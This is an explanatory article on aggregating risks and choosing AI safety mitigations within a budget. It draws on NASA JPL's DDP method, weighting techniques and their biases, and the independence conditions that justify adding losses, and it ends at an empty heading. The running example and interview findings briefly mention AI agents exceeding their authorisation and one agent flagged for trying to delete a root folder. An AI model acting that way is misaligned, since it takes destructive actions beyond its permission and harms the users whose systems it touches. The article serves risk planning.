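# Quantitative risk aggregation and budget-constrained selection of AI safety mitigations

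## What risk aggregation and mitigation selection are

Quantitative risk aggregation combines many separate risks into one figure for expected loss. Budget-constrained selection of mitigations uses that figure to choose among protective measures that together cost more than an organisation can spend. The aim is to find the affordable set that leaves the least expected loss. Spacecraft engineers worked out one well-documented version of the method around 2000. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem, since they have several things to protect, many ways of failing to protect them, and limited money and engineering time.

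### The decision problem

Suppose an organisation is about to release a product. It wants to protect several things, and it has a longer list of events that would damage them and a list of measures that would help, each with a price. The budget rarely covers every measure, so the organisation has to choose among them. Feather (2008), in *Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP)*, counts the lack of money, time, processor capacity and power among the universal features of such decisions, both on the ground and in space.

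The shortage is just as plain in AI. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts named the ten lines of work they thought most important and the ten they thought most cost-effective, counting effort as well as money as a cost. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which are systems that give a language model or similar model tools and let it decide on and carry out several steps towards a user's goal. The developers were more hesitant about mitigations that made the product less valuable or conflicted with the development schedule.

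A ranking is a sensible start, but it isn't enough to decide which measures to buy. The second-ranked measure may stop mostly the same failures as the first, in which case adding it achieves little. Or the top measure may be so expensive that it leaves no budget for two cheaper ones that would have achieved more between them. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California accounted for the first problem in the software for their method, Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP). As Cornford, Dunphy and Feather (2002) explain in *Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency*, the software displays two figures for every measure. The "solo" figure is the reduction in risk the measure would bring by itself, and the "delta" is the further reduction it would bring on top of the measures already selected. The two can be quite different. The delta is what economists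 call a marginal benefit, and because it depends on which other measures are selected, mitigations need to be evaluated together as a portfolio.

The goal is usually to choose the portfolio of measures that minimises residual risk within the project's resources, as in *DDP* (Cornford, Feather and Hicks, 2006). Residual risk is the expected loss that remains once the chosen measures are in place. With only a few measures, one can check every portfolio by hand, but a typical JPL project could have 100 or more. Each measure is either included or left out, so 100 measures give 2^100 possible portfolios.

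An alternative is to fix an acceptable level of risk and look for the cheapest portfolio of mitigations that reaches it. This is probably the more natural approach for a regulator, or for anyone outside the organisation who would bear the harm. But it requires an agreed level of risk, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating developers' pre-release decisions to accept risk. Working from a fixed budget doesn't require an agreed level, but it only identifies the best use of a given sum. If that sum is too small, even the best portfolio may leave a product that nobody should release.

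### Three layers and two tables

An analyst using the method sorts everything relevant into three layers. *A Risk Centric Model for Value Maximization* (Cornford and Feather, 2002) describes objectives as what you want, risks as what can get in the way, and mitigations as what can be done about the risks.

An objective is something the organisation wants to protect or achieve. Each objective has a weight, a number for how much its full loss matters relative to the full loss of another. A risk is a possible event that would damage one or more objectives, and its likelihood is the probability that it occurs in a stated period. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of one or more risks, at a cost. Engineering papers often use "requirement" for objective. Older JPL papers also use "failure mode" for risk and "PACT" (preventative measures, analyses, process controls and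 tests) for mitigation.

Two tables join the layers. The first gives the impact of each risk on each objective, which is the fraction of the objective that is lost if the risk occurs. The second gives the effectiveness of each mitigation against each risk, which is the fraction of the risk that the mitigation removes when used alone. Gay, Menzies and colleagues, in *Finding Robust Solutions in Requirements Models*, call these two tables the core of DDP and illustrate them with a model that has one mitigation, one risk and two objectives. The mitigation costs $10,000 and removes 90% of the risk. Without it, the risk would destroy 10% of one objective and 99% of the other, and each objective is worth 100 points. Real models have the same structure but many more entries. The largest that Gay and colleagues worked with had 32 objectives, 70 risks and 99 mitigations, and Cornford and Feather report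 that each table typically held about 1,000 nonzero entries.

All of a mitigation's benefit comes from the risks it reduces, and no table links mitigations directly to objectives. Cornford and Feather therefore describe risk as the concept that connects benefit with cost. This structure lets a containment specialist estimate how often a sandbox would stop a runaway process without judging how much the company should care about privacy, and it lets whoever sets the weights do so without understanding sandboxes.

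The model also assigns no value to a mitigation that reduces no listed risk, and it counts the harm a mitigation causes only if someone has entered it. The second limitation matters a good deal for AI agents. Lee and colleagues found that developers often controlled risks by restricting the autonomy and adaptability that made their agents useful. An analyst can capture that loss by listing usefulness as an objective or by adding the lost value to the mitigation's cost, but neither table includes a prompt to do so. The same problem occurs in hardware. Cornford and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that may lack data-processing speed. Different processors would fix this, but each may bring additional risks.

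### Expected loss

The simplest case has only one kind of loss, measured in money. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) includes a check of this type for firms considering giving an AI agent wider scope. It multiplies the number of actions the agent performs in a year by the share that are unsafe attempts, the share of those attempts that no control contains, and the loss each time one gets through. The result is an expected annual loss, and a firm can see directly how much a better control would reduce it.

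Most safety decisions involve losses of different kinds. An agent might wipe a customer's server or publish a customer's medical history, and the weights put such different harms on a common scale. For each risk and each objective, the analyst multiplies the likelihood of the risk by its impact on the objective and by the objective's weight. The sum of these products over all objectives and all risks is the expected loss. The residual risk of a portfolio is the same sum, calculated after reducing each risk by the amount the portfolio's mitigations remove. Because likelihood and impact are multiplied, halving how often a leak happens has the same effect on the total as halving the damage it does.

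Adding losses across objectives in this way relies on two assumptions that can fail. The first is separability, which means that a loss to one objective can be valued without knowing what happens to the others. The second is that the weights stay the same however large the losses become.

The usual alternative is to describe risks in words, such as "small" or "serious". Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that these labels give no rational way to compare risks, which people need to do when dividing limited resources among possible failures. Labels also tend to hide dependence between failures. However, she calls expected loss a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk. A 50% chance of losing 2% of everything has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing everything, but a risk-averse decision-maker would be right to treat them differently.

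She also separates the risk analysis, which should rest on facts, from the decision, where the decision-maker's preferences belong. In the three-layer model, the weights are clearly preferences, while likelihood and effectiveness are estimates about the world. Impact is harder to classify. The number of records a leak would expose is a factual matter, but somebody still has to judge whether exposing them amounts to losing a tenth of privacy or most of it.

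### Where the approach came from

The likelihoods and consequences come from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for systems whose worst failures had rarely or never happened. The method took shape in nuclear power, where Paté-Cornell points to a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of the first detailed analyses. Analysts began with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and worked out what sequence of events could follow and what state the plant would be in afterward. They then estimated the consequences of a release from the amount of radioactive material, the weather and the number of people in its path. Because there were almost no statistics on such accidents, they had to use Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including expert judgement.

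Decision analysis contributed the other half, a theory of what to do with the probabilities. It starts from axioms about rational preference that go back to the mathematician John von Neumann. One of them rules out circular preferences, so a person who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A. If someone's preferences obey the axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the best option is always the one with the highest expected utility. A weighted sum of losses is related to that utility function but much simpler.

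DDP combined the two in a form that a project team could fill in. By the late 1990s NASA routinely taught risk as likelihood times severity, and a course on risk management by NASA (1999) presents it as a plain formula. Project managers still lacked a way to get from the formula to a plan. Steven Cornford, a physicist at JPL, had been looking for a quantitative basis for choosing pre-launch environmental tests for spacecraft hardware. He pictured design rules, inspections and tests as a series of filters between a mission and everything that could make it fail. Some failures met more filters than they warranted, while others reached the mission unfiltered. The work grew from environmental tests to whole reliability programmes and then, with Martin Feather and others, into DDP, which the team presented at an aerospace conference in 2001.

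DDP is deliberately simpler and cruder than a full probabilistic assessment. It doesn't model accident sequences, and it uses a single number for how much each risk would harm each objective. A group of experts can fill in tables of these numbers in a few half-day sessions while a design is still on paper. Cornford and colleagues suggest using the results to pick out the largest risks for more detailed analysis. Feather recounts that DDP was first meant for planning hardware inspections and tests late in development, but was soon used mostly in early design, when teams have little information and many critical decisions to make.

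Both styles have since spread to software and AI. *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) applies DDP to the security of an online immunisation system, with security properties such as confidentiality and integrity in the top layer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is closer to the nuclear tradition. It models the steps of cyberattacks carried out with and without help from language models, and lists directing scarce mitigation resources as one use for the results.

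### A running example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A developer is preparing to release an AI agent that can read files, run code and act on the systems its users connect it to. The developer has three objectives, with weights that add up to 1.

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| A: no harm to others through misuse | 0.5 |
| B: connected systems stay intact | 0.3 |
| C: personal data stay private | 0.2 |

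On these weights a complete failure to prevent misuse counts as much as the complete loss of both other objectives.

The developer has identified three risks. Each risk's likelihood is the probability that it occurs in the first year after release, and its impact is the fraction of the objective lost if it does.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact on A | Impact on B | Impact on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
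| R1: help to a malicious user | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R2: agent exceeds its authorisation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| R3: data leak | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In R1, someone uses the agent to hurt other people, for instance by having it write malicious code. In R2, the agent does something it had no permission to do, which can happen without bad intent from anyone. R3 is mainly a privacy failure, but it also slightly damages B, since leaked data can include passwords. At least R2 and R3 are close to what developers worry about in practice. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, 8 of the 35 developers raised the risk of agents violating the policies set for them, and 10 raised threats to the tools and systems around the agent. One participant's security team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". The sharing of sensitive information also came up.

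Four mitigations are available. Costs are in arbitrary units, and the other columns give the fraction of each risk that a mitigation removes when used alone.

| Mitigation | Cost | Effect on R1 | Effect on R2 | Effect on R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: input and output classifier | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| M2: safety training | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| M3: restricted execution environment | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
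| M4: action monitoring | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The classifier (M1) is a separate model that screens users' requests and the agent's answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. Safety training (M2) changes the agent itself, so that it more often refuses harmful requests and follows its instructions. The restricted environment (M3) limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. It does nothing about R1, because an agent with restricted access can still give a malicious user useful advice. Action monitoring (M4) checks what the agent does and stops it when something looks wrong.

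The budget is 9, and all four mitigations together would cost 18.

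## Listing the objectives and setting their weights

The developer in the running example gives its three objectives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Nobody can judge these weights until the developer has decided which objectives to include and what a complete loss of each would look like.

### Drawing up the list

First drafts of the list of objectives tend to mix ends with means. A team might list "nobody comes to harm through misuse" next to "the agent refuses harmful requests". Asking why each item matters usually separates the two. Refusals matter because they keep people from harm, so refusing is a means and belongs with the mitigations in the three-layer model. If it stays among the objectives, a successful attack counts twice, once as a failure to refuse and once as the harm that follows.

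Two objectives can also overlap. Suppose the team adds "the company keeps its good name". Most of what would hurt the company's name is a misuse case, a wiped server or a leak, which the list already covers. The new objective should stay only if it represents something else, such as lost sales. It is still fine for one risk to damage two objectives, as R3 does, because exposed data and compromised systems are separate harms.

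Cost is not among the objectives here because the budget already limits it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, also leaves cost out of the weighting and compares it with the total benefit afterwards. Many analysts do include cost as an objective, as in 38 of the 61 environmental and energy decisions that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) collected in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*

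The list should cover everything relevant but be as short as possible, as Pöyhönen advises in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998). Long lists spread the weight thinly. Marttunen and colleagues found that in all ten of the decisions with more than 20 objectives, over two-thirds of the weights were 0.05 or less. In three decisions with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight smallest weights added up to as much as the largest. Some participants may have wanted such small weights, but the length of the list may equally have produced them. The largest DDP models could have the same problem.

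Each objective then needs a scale, ideally one that measures it directly, such as the number of people whose data leak. Where no direct measure exists, the team can construct a scale by describing each level, or use a proxy, an indirect measure such as the share of harmful requests that the agent answers. Data for proxies are often available, but whoever sets the weights then has to work out how the proxy relates to the harm. According to Marttunen and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues (1987) found that people comparing pollution controls consistently gave too much weight to emissions relative to the illness that emissions cause.

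A scale also needs a stated worst and best level. Without them, nobody can say what an impact of 0.7 amounts to. The developer might choose these levels for the first year after release:

| Objective | Best level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|
| A: no harm to others through misuse | No victims | 1,000 victims of crimes the agent helped with |
| B: connected systems stay intact | No systems disabled | 1,000 customer systems disabled |
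| C: personal data stay private | Nobody's data exposed | 100,000 people's data exposed |

R3's impact of 0.7 on C now means that a leak exposes 70,000 people. The worst level should be bad but possible to reach, because if it were "everyone on Earth", any realistic leak would have an impact close to zero. An analyst can instead set the ends of the scale to the best and worst of the options being compared, but then adding an option may shift the range. Fixed levels are probably safer for choosing mitigations, since the list of candidates keeps changing.

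### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, an objective's weight represents how much moving from worst to best on that objective is worth, compared with the same move on another. General statements of importance are hard to use as weights because they leave out the size of that move. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job-seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. That person still wouldn't take a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more but is worse in every other respect.

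Dividing an objective's weight by its range gives how much each unit adds to the loss. C has a weight of 0.2 and a range of 100,000 people, so each exposed person adds 0.000002, if everyone counts the same. A has a weight of 0.5 and a range of 1,000 victims, so each victim adds 0.0005, and one victim of misuse counts as much as 250 people whose data leak.

Suppose the team realises that leaks could expose 300,000 people and moves C's worst level there. Nobody's values have changed, so one victim should still equal 250 exposed people. Because C's range is now three times as large, its weight has to triple relative to the others, from 0.2 to 0.6. Dividing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 by their sum of 1.4 gives new weights of 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. R3's impact on C falls from 0.7 to 0.23, since 70,000 people are now a smaller part of the range. If the team corrects the impact but leaves the weights alone,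 it makes one victim equal to 750 exposed people and so cuts the value of privacy to a third, probably without noticing.

The same holds for any method that takes a weighted average. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that if the weights stay constant, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales.

Marttunen and colleagues describe two cases where weighting seems to have gone wrong. In a decision about wind farms, one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but was more likely thinking of acceptance and cost in general. In the other case, participants rated importance directly and gave economic objectives a low weight. The most expensive option ranked first, which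 surprised two of the stakeholders.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the question used to set the weights includes each objective's range from worst to best. The British government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes the method as critical to making trade-offs because it combines a criterion's importance with the size of the gap between best and worst. The method works as follows for the developer's three objectives.

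1. The team imagines a year in which everything is at its worst level: 1,000 victims of misuse, 1,000 disabled systems and 100,000 people's data exposed.
2. The team may move one objective from its worst level to its best. It picks A and gives that swing 100 points.
3. Back in the same terrible year, the team asks which swing it would pick if A were not on offer. It picks B, judges this swing to be worth 60% as much as A's, and gives it 60 points.
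4. The team judges the swing on C to be worth 40% as much as A's and gives it 40 points.
5. The points add up to 200. Dividing each score by 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The team can check these answers by looking at what they imply. The swings on B and C total 100 points, so the team should be indifferent between the swing on A alone and the swings on both B and C. It should also accept that one victim counts as much as 250 exposed people. If either implication looks wrong, the team should revise the points.

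Swing weighting has its own bias, because the 100 points given to the first swing act as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) cites an experiment by Rezaei (2021) in which the true weights were known. People using swing weighting gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones. If the developer's team made the same error, A's weight should be above 0.5.

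### Other ways of setting weights

In direct rating, people state the weights as numbers. In SMART, a common version, they give the least important objective 10 points and score the others relative to it. This is quick, and people are willing to answer. But the question usually leaves out the range over which each objective varies, and the starting number affects the result. Pöyhönen found that people tend to move away from it in even steps. In her illustration, someone weighting four attributes might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART and 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The top attribute then gets a weight of 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting. She concludes that the numbers mostly reflect how people rank the attributes, and that no weighting method is superior as long as an analyst takes people through consistency checks.

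The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed, has people compare objectives two at a time. They choose phrases from "equally important" to "extremely more important", and the method turns these into whole numbers from 1 to 9. This lets people compare things they can't measure. The method also collects more comparisons than it needs, which reveals contradictions. But whole numbers are coarse, so rounding can change the weights. The developer's weights imply ratios of 1.67 between A and B, 2.5 between A and C, and 1.5 between B and C. Rounding these up to 2, 3 and 2 produces weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 for A, B and C. The scale also limits how much weight one objective can get. With ten objectives, the maximum is 0.5.

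The phrases are also a problem. Pöyhönen and her co-authors tried a second scale, on which "strongly more important" stood for 2.33 instead of 5. People chose the phrase nearly as often (18% of answers, compared with 22% on the first scale), although it now meant something much weaker.

AHP can also score the options themselves as shares that add up to 1 under each objective. Adding an option can then change the order of the existing ones, which is called rank reversal. For example, if option X scores 0.2 and option Y 0.8 on one objective, and X scores 0.75 and Y 0.25 on a second objective with equal weight, Y leads by 0.525 to 0.475. Adding Z, an exact copy of Y, changes the shares to 0.11 for X and 0.44 each for Y and Z on the first objective, and to 0.6 for X and 0.2 each for Y and Z on the second. X now leads Y by 0.36 to 0.32, though neither option has changed. The cause is similar to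 that of the error with C's range, because the scales changed but the weights did not. Lists of mitigations often contain near-duplicates, such as two versions of one classifier, so this is a serious objection to using AHP scores here.

The even swaps method compares portfolios without using weights. Suppose one portfolio leaves 200 victims and 50,000 people exposed, and another leaves 300 victims and 10,000 exposed. The team asks how many extra victims would cancel out the benefit of reducing the first portfolio's exposure from 50,000 people to 10,000. If it answers 160, the first portfolio is as good as an imaginary one with 360 victims and 10,000 exposed. That matches the second portfolio on privacy, so the team can compare victims alone, and the second is better because it leaves 300 rather than 360.

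Elahi and Yu, in *Requirements Trade-offs Analysis by Pairwise Comparison of Alternatives and Automated Even Swaps*, argue for this approach in early software design, where stakeholders' numbers are often biased and nobody can measure a system that hasn't been built yet. They apply it to the Ontario transport ministry's choice between its old traffic management system and a new web-based one. The approach is attractive for choosing between two or three finalists, because people only have to judge concrete exchanges, but it doesn't produce a rate that a computer could apply to every possible portfolio.

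Equal weights can be set without asking any questions. The best-known case for them is Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which showed that adding up standardised predictors with equal weights often forecasts outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts do. Dawes could compare his forecasts with the actual grades, but a developer has no outcome against which to check how much privacy ought to count. Equal weights also aren't neutral, because the trade-offs they imply depend on the ranges, as with any other weights. With the levels in the table, they would make one victim of misuse count as much as 100 exposed people instead of 250. They are useful as a baseline and as protection against an analyst who adjusts the weights to get a favoured answer.

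### How the questions distort the answers

An objective's weight should increase with the width of its range, but people don't adjust it enough. Von Nitzsch and Weber showed this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) by varying the ranges and eliciting weights with two methods, a regression procedure and direct ratios. The adjustment was too small with both, though the error was smaller with the regression procedure. They also found that weights given for the range people intuitively had in mind were no better. If the developer's team made only half the necessary adjustment when C's range tripled, C's weight would rise from 0.2 to about 0.31 instead of 0.43.

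In the experiments that Marttunen and colleagues review, stating the ranges in the question reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Pöyhönen saw no clear difference when she added ranges to AHP questions. She attributes this partly to the design of her experiment.

Weights also depend on how finely the list divides each objective. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives spelled out in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker with those that derive weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers attribute this to details bringing an objective more readily to mind.

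Jacobi and Hobbs offer another mechanism in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). They suppose that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. For example, someone might think objective C deserves a weight of 0.2 but move only halfway there from the equal share. With three objectives, C starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.27. If the analyst splits C into customers', employees' and strangers' data, the list has five items, so C's three parts start at a combined 0.6 and end at 0.4.

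Warning people about the bias does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with students and local residents in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the residents still showed it, and the total weight grew in proportion to the number of parts. The students' results may overstate the training's effect, since some of them treated the task as an exercise in calculation. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, report that understanding the method and knowing about the biases can make them less frequent, but the groups they tested were small.

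Another remedy is to weight A, B and C first and then divide C's share among its parts, but this can produce the opposite error. If seven equally important concerns are split between two headings, two under one and five under the other, the larger heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller, and people seldom adjust for this. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from 23 real decisions with headings of unequal size. In 71% of the sets, the average concern under the smallest heading got more weight than the average concern under the largest. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the concerns under the smaller headings may have mattered more.

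However, weights in real decisions don't generally tend towards equality. Across 96 sets of weights, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. People with a stake in a decision may have firmer views than students in a laboratory. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) nevertheless lists equal weighting among the biases that are hard to correct.

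Changing the procedure seems to reduce bias more reliably than changing the people. Sun and colleagues tested 336 participants on the trade-off procedure, which derives weights from pairs of options that a person finds equally good. The weights depended on whether the analyst built the pairs around the most or the least important attribute, and using both kinds of pairs reduced the bias. The developer should keep A, B and C at a similar level of detail, ask about stated ranges, and repeat the exercise with one objective split up. If the total weight for that objective changes, the team should discuss why before using either figure.

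### Whose weights count

The developer's staff, its customers and the public have different things to lose. Customers own most of the systems and data that B and C protect. The victims of misuse may never have heard of the product. The weights therefore depend largely on who is invited to set them. In the decisions that Marttunen and colleagues collected, environmental objectives received a mean weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. One likely reason is that many participants cared especially about the environment and few would have had to pay.

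A common response to disagreement is to average. Suppose the three groups answer as follows:

| Group | A: misuse | B: systems | C: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Users | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Public | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average matches the weights in the running example, but no group's weights are close to it, and each group puts a different objective first. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages tend towards even weights and don't describe individuals. A reader who sees only the average in the bottom row would mistake a sharp conflict for moderate agreement. Reporting only the mean across all participants is common, occurring in 20 of the 61 decisions.

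It is better to keep the sets of weights separate and run the selection once with each, since the disagreement may not change which mitigations come out best. A group can also state weights as intervals, such as 0.05 to 0.45 for C, and narrow them only as far as needed to make the choice. Pöyhönen and her co-authors tried this with groups comparing traffic plans and found that it gave structure to the discussion.

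Another proposal, from Reichert and colleagues (2015), is that experts judge the technical details and stakeholders or the public weight only the broad objectives. This suits the three-layer model well, although Marttunen and colleagues warn that lay people may find broad objectives hard to interpret. Some people will also refuse to trade a value such as human safety against money at any exchange rate. For them, a fixed limit on harm probably fits better than a very large weight.

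If the groups' weights still lead to different portfolios, someone has to decide whose weights to use, because no formula can settle that. In some of the decisions that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed, analysts weighted participants by their power in the decision process. Weighting by power at least makes the choice visible, but for an AI agent it would give the least say to the strangers whom A is meant to protect.

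## When losses to separate objectives may be added

The developer's weighted losses can be added only if they are separable. For example, the loss from disabled systems must be the same whether or not personal data have also leaked. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions that justify adding, which are stricter when it is uncertain which losses will occur.

### Adding losses that are certain

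Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the fraction of each objective lost, from 0 at its best level to 1 at its worst, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights, which sum to 1. The total loss is then

loss = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Decision analysts usually write this sum for value instead of loss, with 1 as the best level, and call it an additive value function. The scale for each objective can be nonlinear, so if a leak of the first 1,000 people's data matters more than a leak of the last 1,000's, the analyst can build that into x₃.

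With three or more objectives, an additive function fits a person's preferences if and only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that trade-offs within any group of objectives do not depend on the levels of the other objectives. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, credit this result to the economist Gerard Debreu (*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, 1960) and to a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

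With the developer's weights and ranges, one victim of misuse counts as much as 1.67 disabled systems. Under preferential independence, that rate is the same in a year without leaks as in a year when 100,000 people's data leaks. The rate might change if customers need working systems to warn the people affected by a leak. A disabled system would then matter more after a large leak, and one victim might count only as much as one disabled system.

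Even when preferential independence holds, the analyst must find the right scale for each objective, and asking about the objectives one at a time can produce the wrong scales. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a term for annual consumption. These preferences are preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6, while the midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 0.447. Adding up the natural answers can rank lives wrongly. For example, with equal weights on quality and length, and a range of 0 to 50 years, the sum ranks two years in perfect health above 25 years at quality 0.5. If consumption is the same, the person's own formula ranks the 25 years higher, at 2.5 against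 1.4.

The natural answers are wrong because better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. Separate scales are safe only if the objectives also satisfy what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one objective is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The tables in DDP depend on this too, because experts enter the damage to each objective separately.

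Analysts often add up attributes without checking the independence conditions that justify adding them. Smith and Dyer describe a US Air Force study that added up 134 attributes and gave only "standard decision analysis techniques" as its method. Other published applications mention preferential independence but not difference independence. Smith had thought preferential independence was enough, and the paper grew out of his argument with Dyer about it.

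### Why uncertainty requires a stronger condition

Preferential independence only concerns outcomes that are certain. Suppose the loss is 0.3 if either one of two objectives is lost and 1 if both are. An additive model with weights of 0.5 puts these losses at 0.5 and 1. It overstates the smaller loss but still ranks the outcomes correctly, with losing nothing best and losing both worst. If the developer knew what each option would lead to, the additive model would pick the right one.

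A risk, however, is a gamble, and choosing between gambles requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. Consider two gambles over the same two objectives:

| Gamble | Expected loss | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of losing both or neither | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of losing only the first or only the second | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 |

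The developer should clearly prefer the second gamble, whose loss is 0.3 whatever the outcome. The two gambles score the same under the additive model because, in both, each objective has a 50% chance of being lost.

An additive score therefore doesn't depend on whether losses occur together, and it can understate the severity of catastrophes that affect every objective at once. In this case, it treats losing both objectives as twice as bad as losing one, when it is 3.3 times as bad. A developer relying on the score would be indifferent between preventing one double loss and preventing two equally likely single losses, although the double loss has a severity of 1 and the two single losses have a combined severity of 0.6. The score would also assign no benefit to a mitigation that only made losses happen separately instead of together, without changing each objective's probability of loss.

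Losses to separate objectives may be added when a person's preferences satisfy additive independence. Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defined this condition through indifference between special pairs of gambles, and showed that where it holds, the utility of an outcome is a sum with one term per objective. Bacchus and Grove's *Graphical models for preference and utility* (2013) put the condition in terms of probabilities, so that preferences may depend on the probability of each level of each objective, but not on any correlation between objectives.

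For example, a person might assign a utility of 5 to having both health and wealth, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone, and 0 to neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person instead has a 50% chance of having both and a 50% chance of having neither, it is 2.5. Additive independence fails because the expected utilities differ even though the chance of being healthy and the chance of being wealthy are each 50% in both cases.

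Adding separate losses can also overstate the joint loss. Suppose that, for someone with both health and wealth, losing only health is a loss of 4 and losing only wealth is a loss of 3, but losing both is a loss of 5. Adding the single losses would give 7. A developer could face a similar overlap if a customer's system holds nothing of value once its data are public.

Preferential independence doesn't imply additive independence because it doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes. Stretching an additive scale while keeping outcomes in the same order doesn't change choices between outcomes that are certain, but it can reverse choices between gambles. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* derives the general form of utility function that preferential independence allows when more of each objective is better, and the sum is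 one special case of that form.

### The lottery test

The two gambles in the table also serve as a practical test. For A and B, the developer's team would compare these two years:

1. A coin toss decides between a year with 1,000 victims of misuse and 1,000 disabled systems, and a year with neither.
2. A coin toss decides between a year with 1,000 victims and no disabled systems, and a year with 1,000 disabled systems and no victims.

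If the team is indifferent, it can add losses to A and B, at least at these levels. If it prefers the second year, losing both is worse than the sum of the two single losses, and if it prefers the first, less bad. The team should repeat the test for A and C and for B and C, and then for some partial losses, since two small incidents may not interact even if two disasters would.

The team can run the test before it has agreed on weights for the objectives. Each objective has the same chance of being lost in both years, so the weights cancel out.

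Indifference is reasonable in some cases. A stranger defrauded with the agent's help is no worse off if a company elsewhere also loses its servers. If the team counts only harm to separate people, adding the losses may be fine. The team is more likely to prefer the second year if the same engineers would have to deal with both emergencies, or if the company could survive one disaster but not two. The team should say which of these reasons it has, because the choice of remedy depends on it.

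The analyst can't tell from swing weights whether adding is justified, because the team divides its points by their total and the weights sum to 1 either way. The analyst can instead ask about each objective separately. For objective A, the team compares losing A alone for certain with a gamble that loses everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. The value of p at which the team is indifferent is the harm of losing A alone, on a scale where the harm of losing everything is 1. In the case above, p would be 0.3 for each of the two objectives. These add up to 0.6, and the missing 0.4 is the extra harm of losing both at once.

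### Redefining the objectives

If the test fails, the easiest remedy may be to revise the list of objectives. In *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, Keeney (1981) recommends diagnosing why the objectives interact, then splitting them or transforming them into a new set whose members interact less.

Suppose the extra 0.4 arises because the company can handle one emergency but not two. The team could add "the company can contain and repair incidents" as a third objective, which is lost only when both of the others are. A weighted sum with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 then correctly gives 0.3 for losing either original objective alone and 1 for losing both. The new objective also lets the team credit a mitigation such as a larger response team.

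Adding a third objective works well if a single risk damages both of the original objectives, because the analyst can enter that risk's impact on the third in the table. It works less well if two unrelated risks occur in the same year. Neither would destroy the company's ability to respond by itself, so the analyst would enter zero for both under the new objective, and the analysis would miss the damage they do together. Lengthening the list of objectives also affects the weights.

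### The multiplicative form

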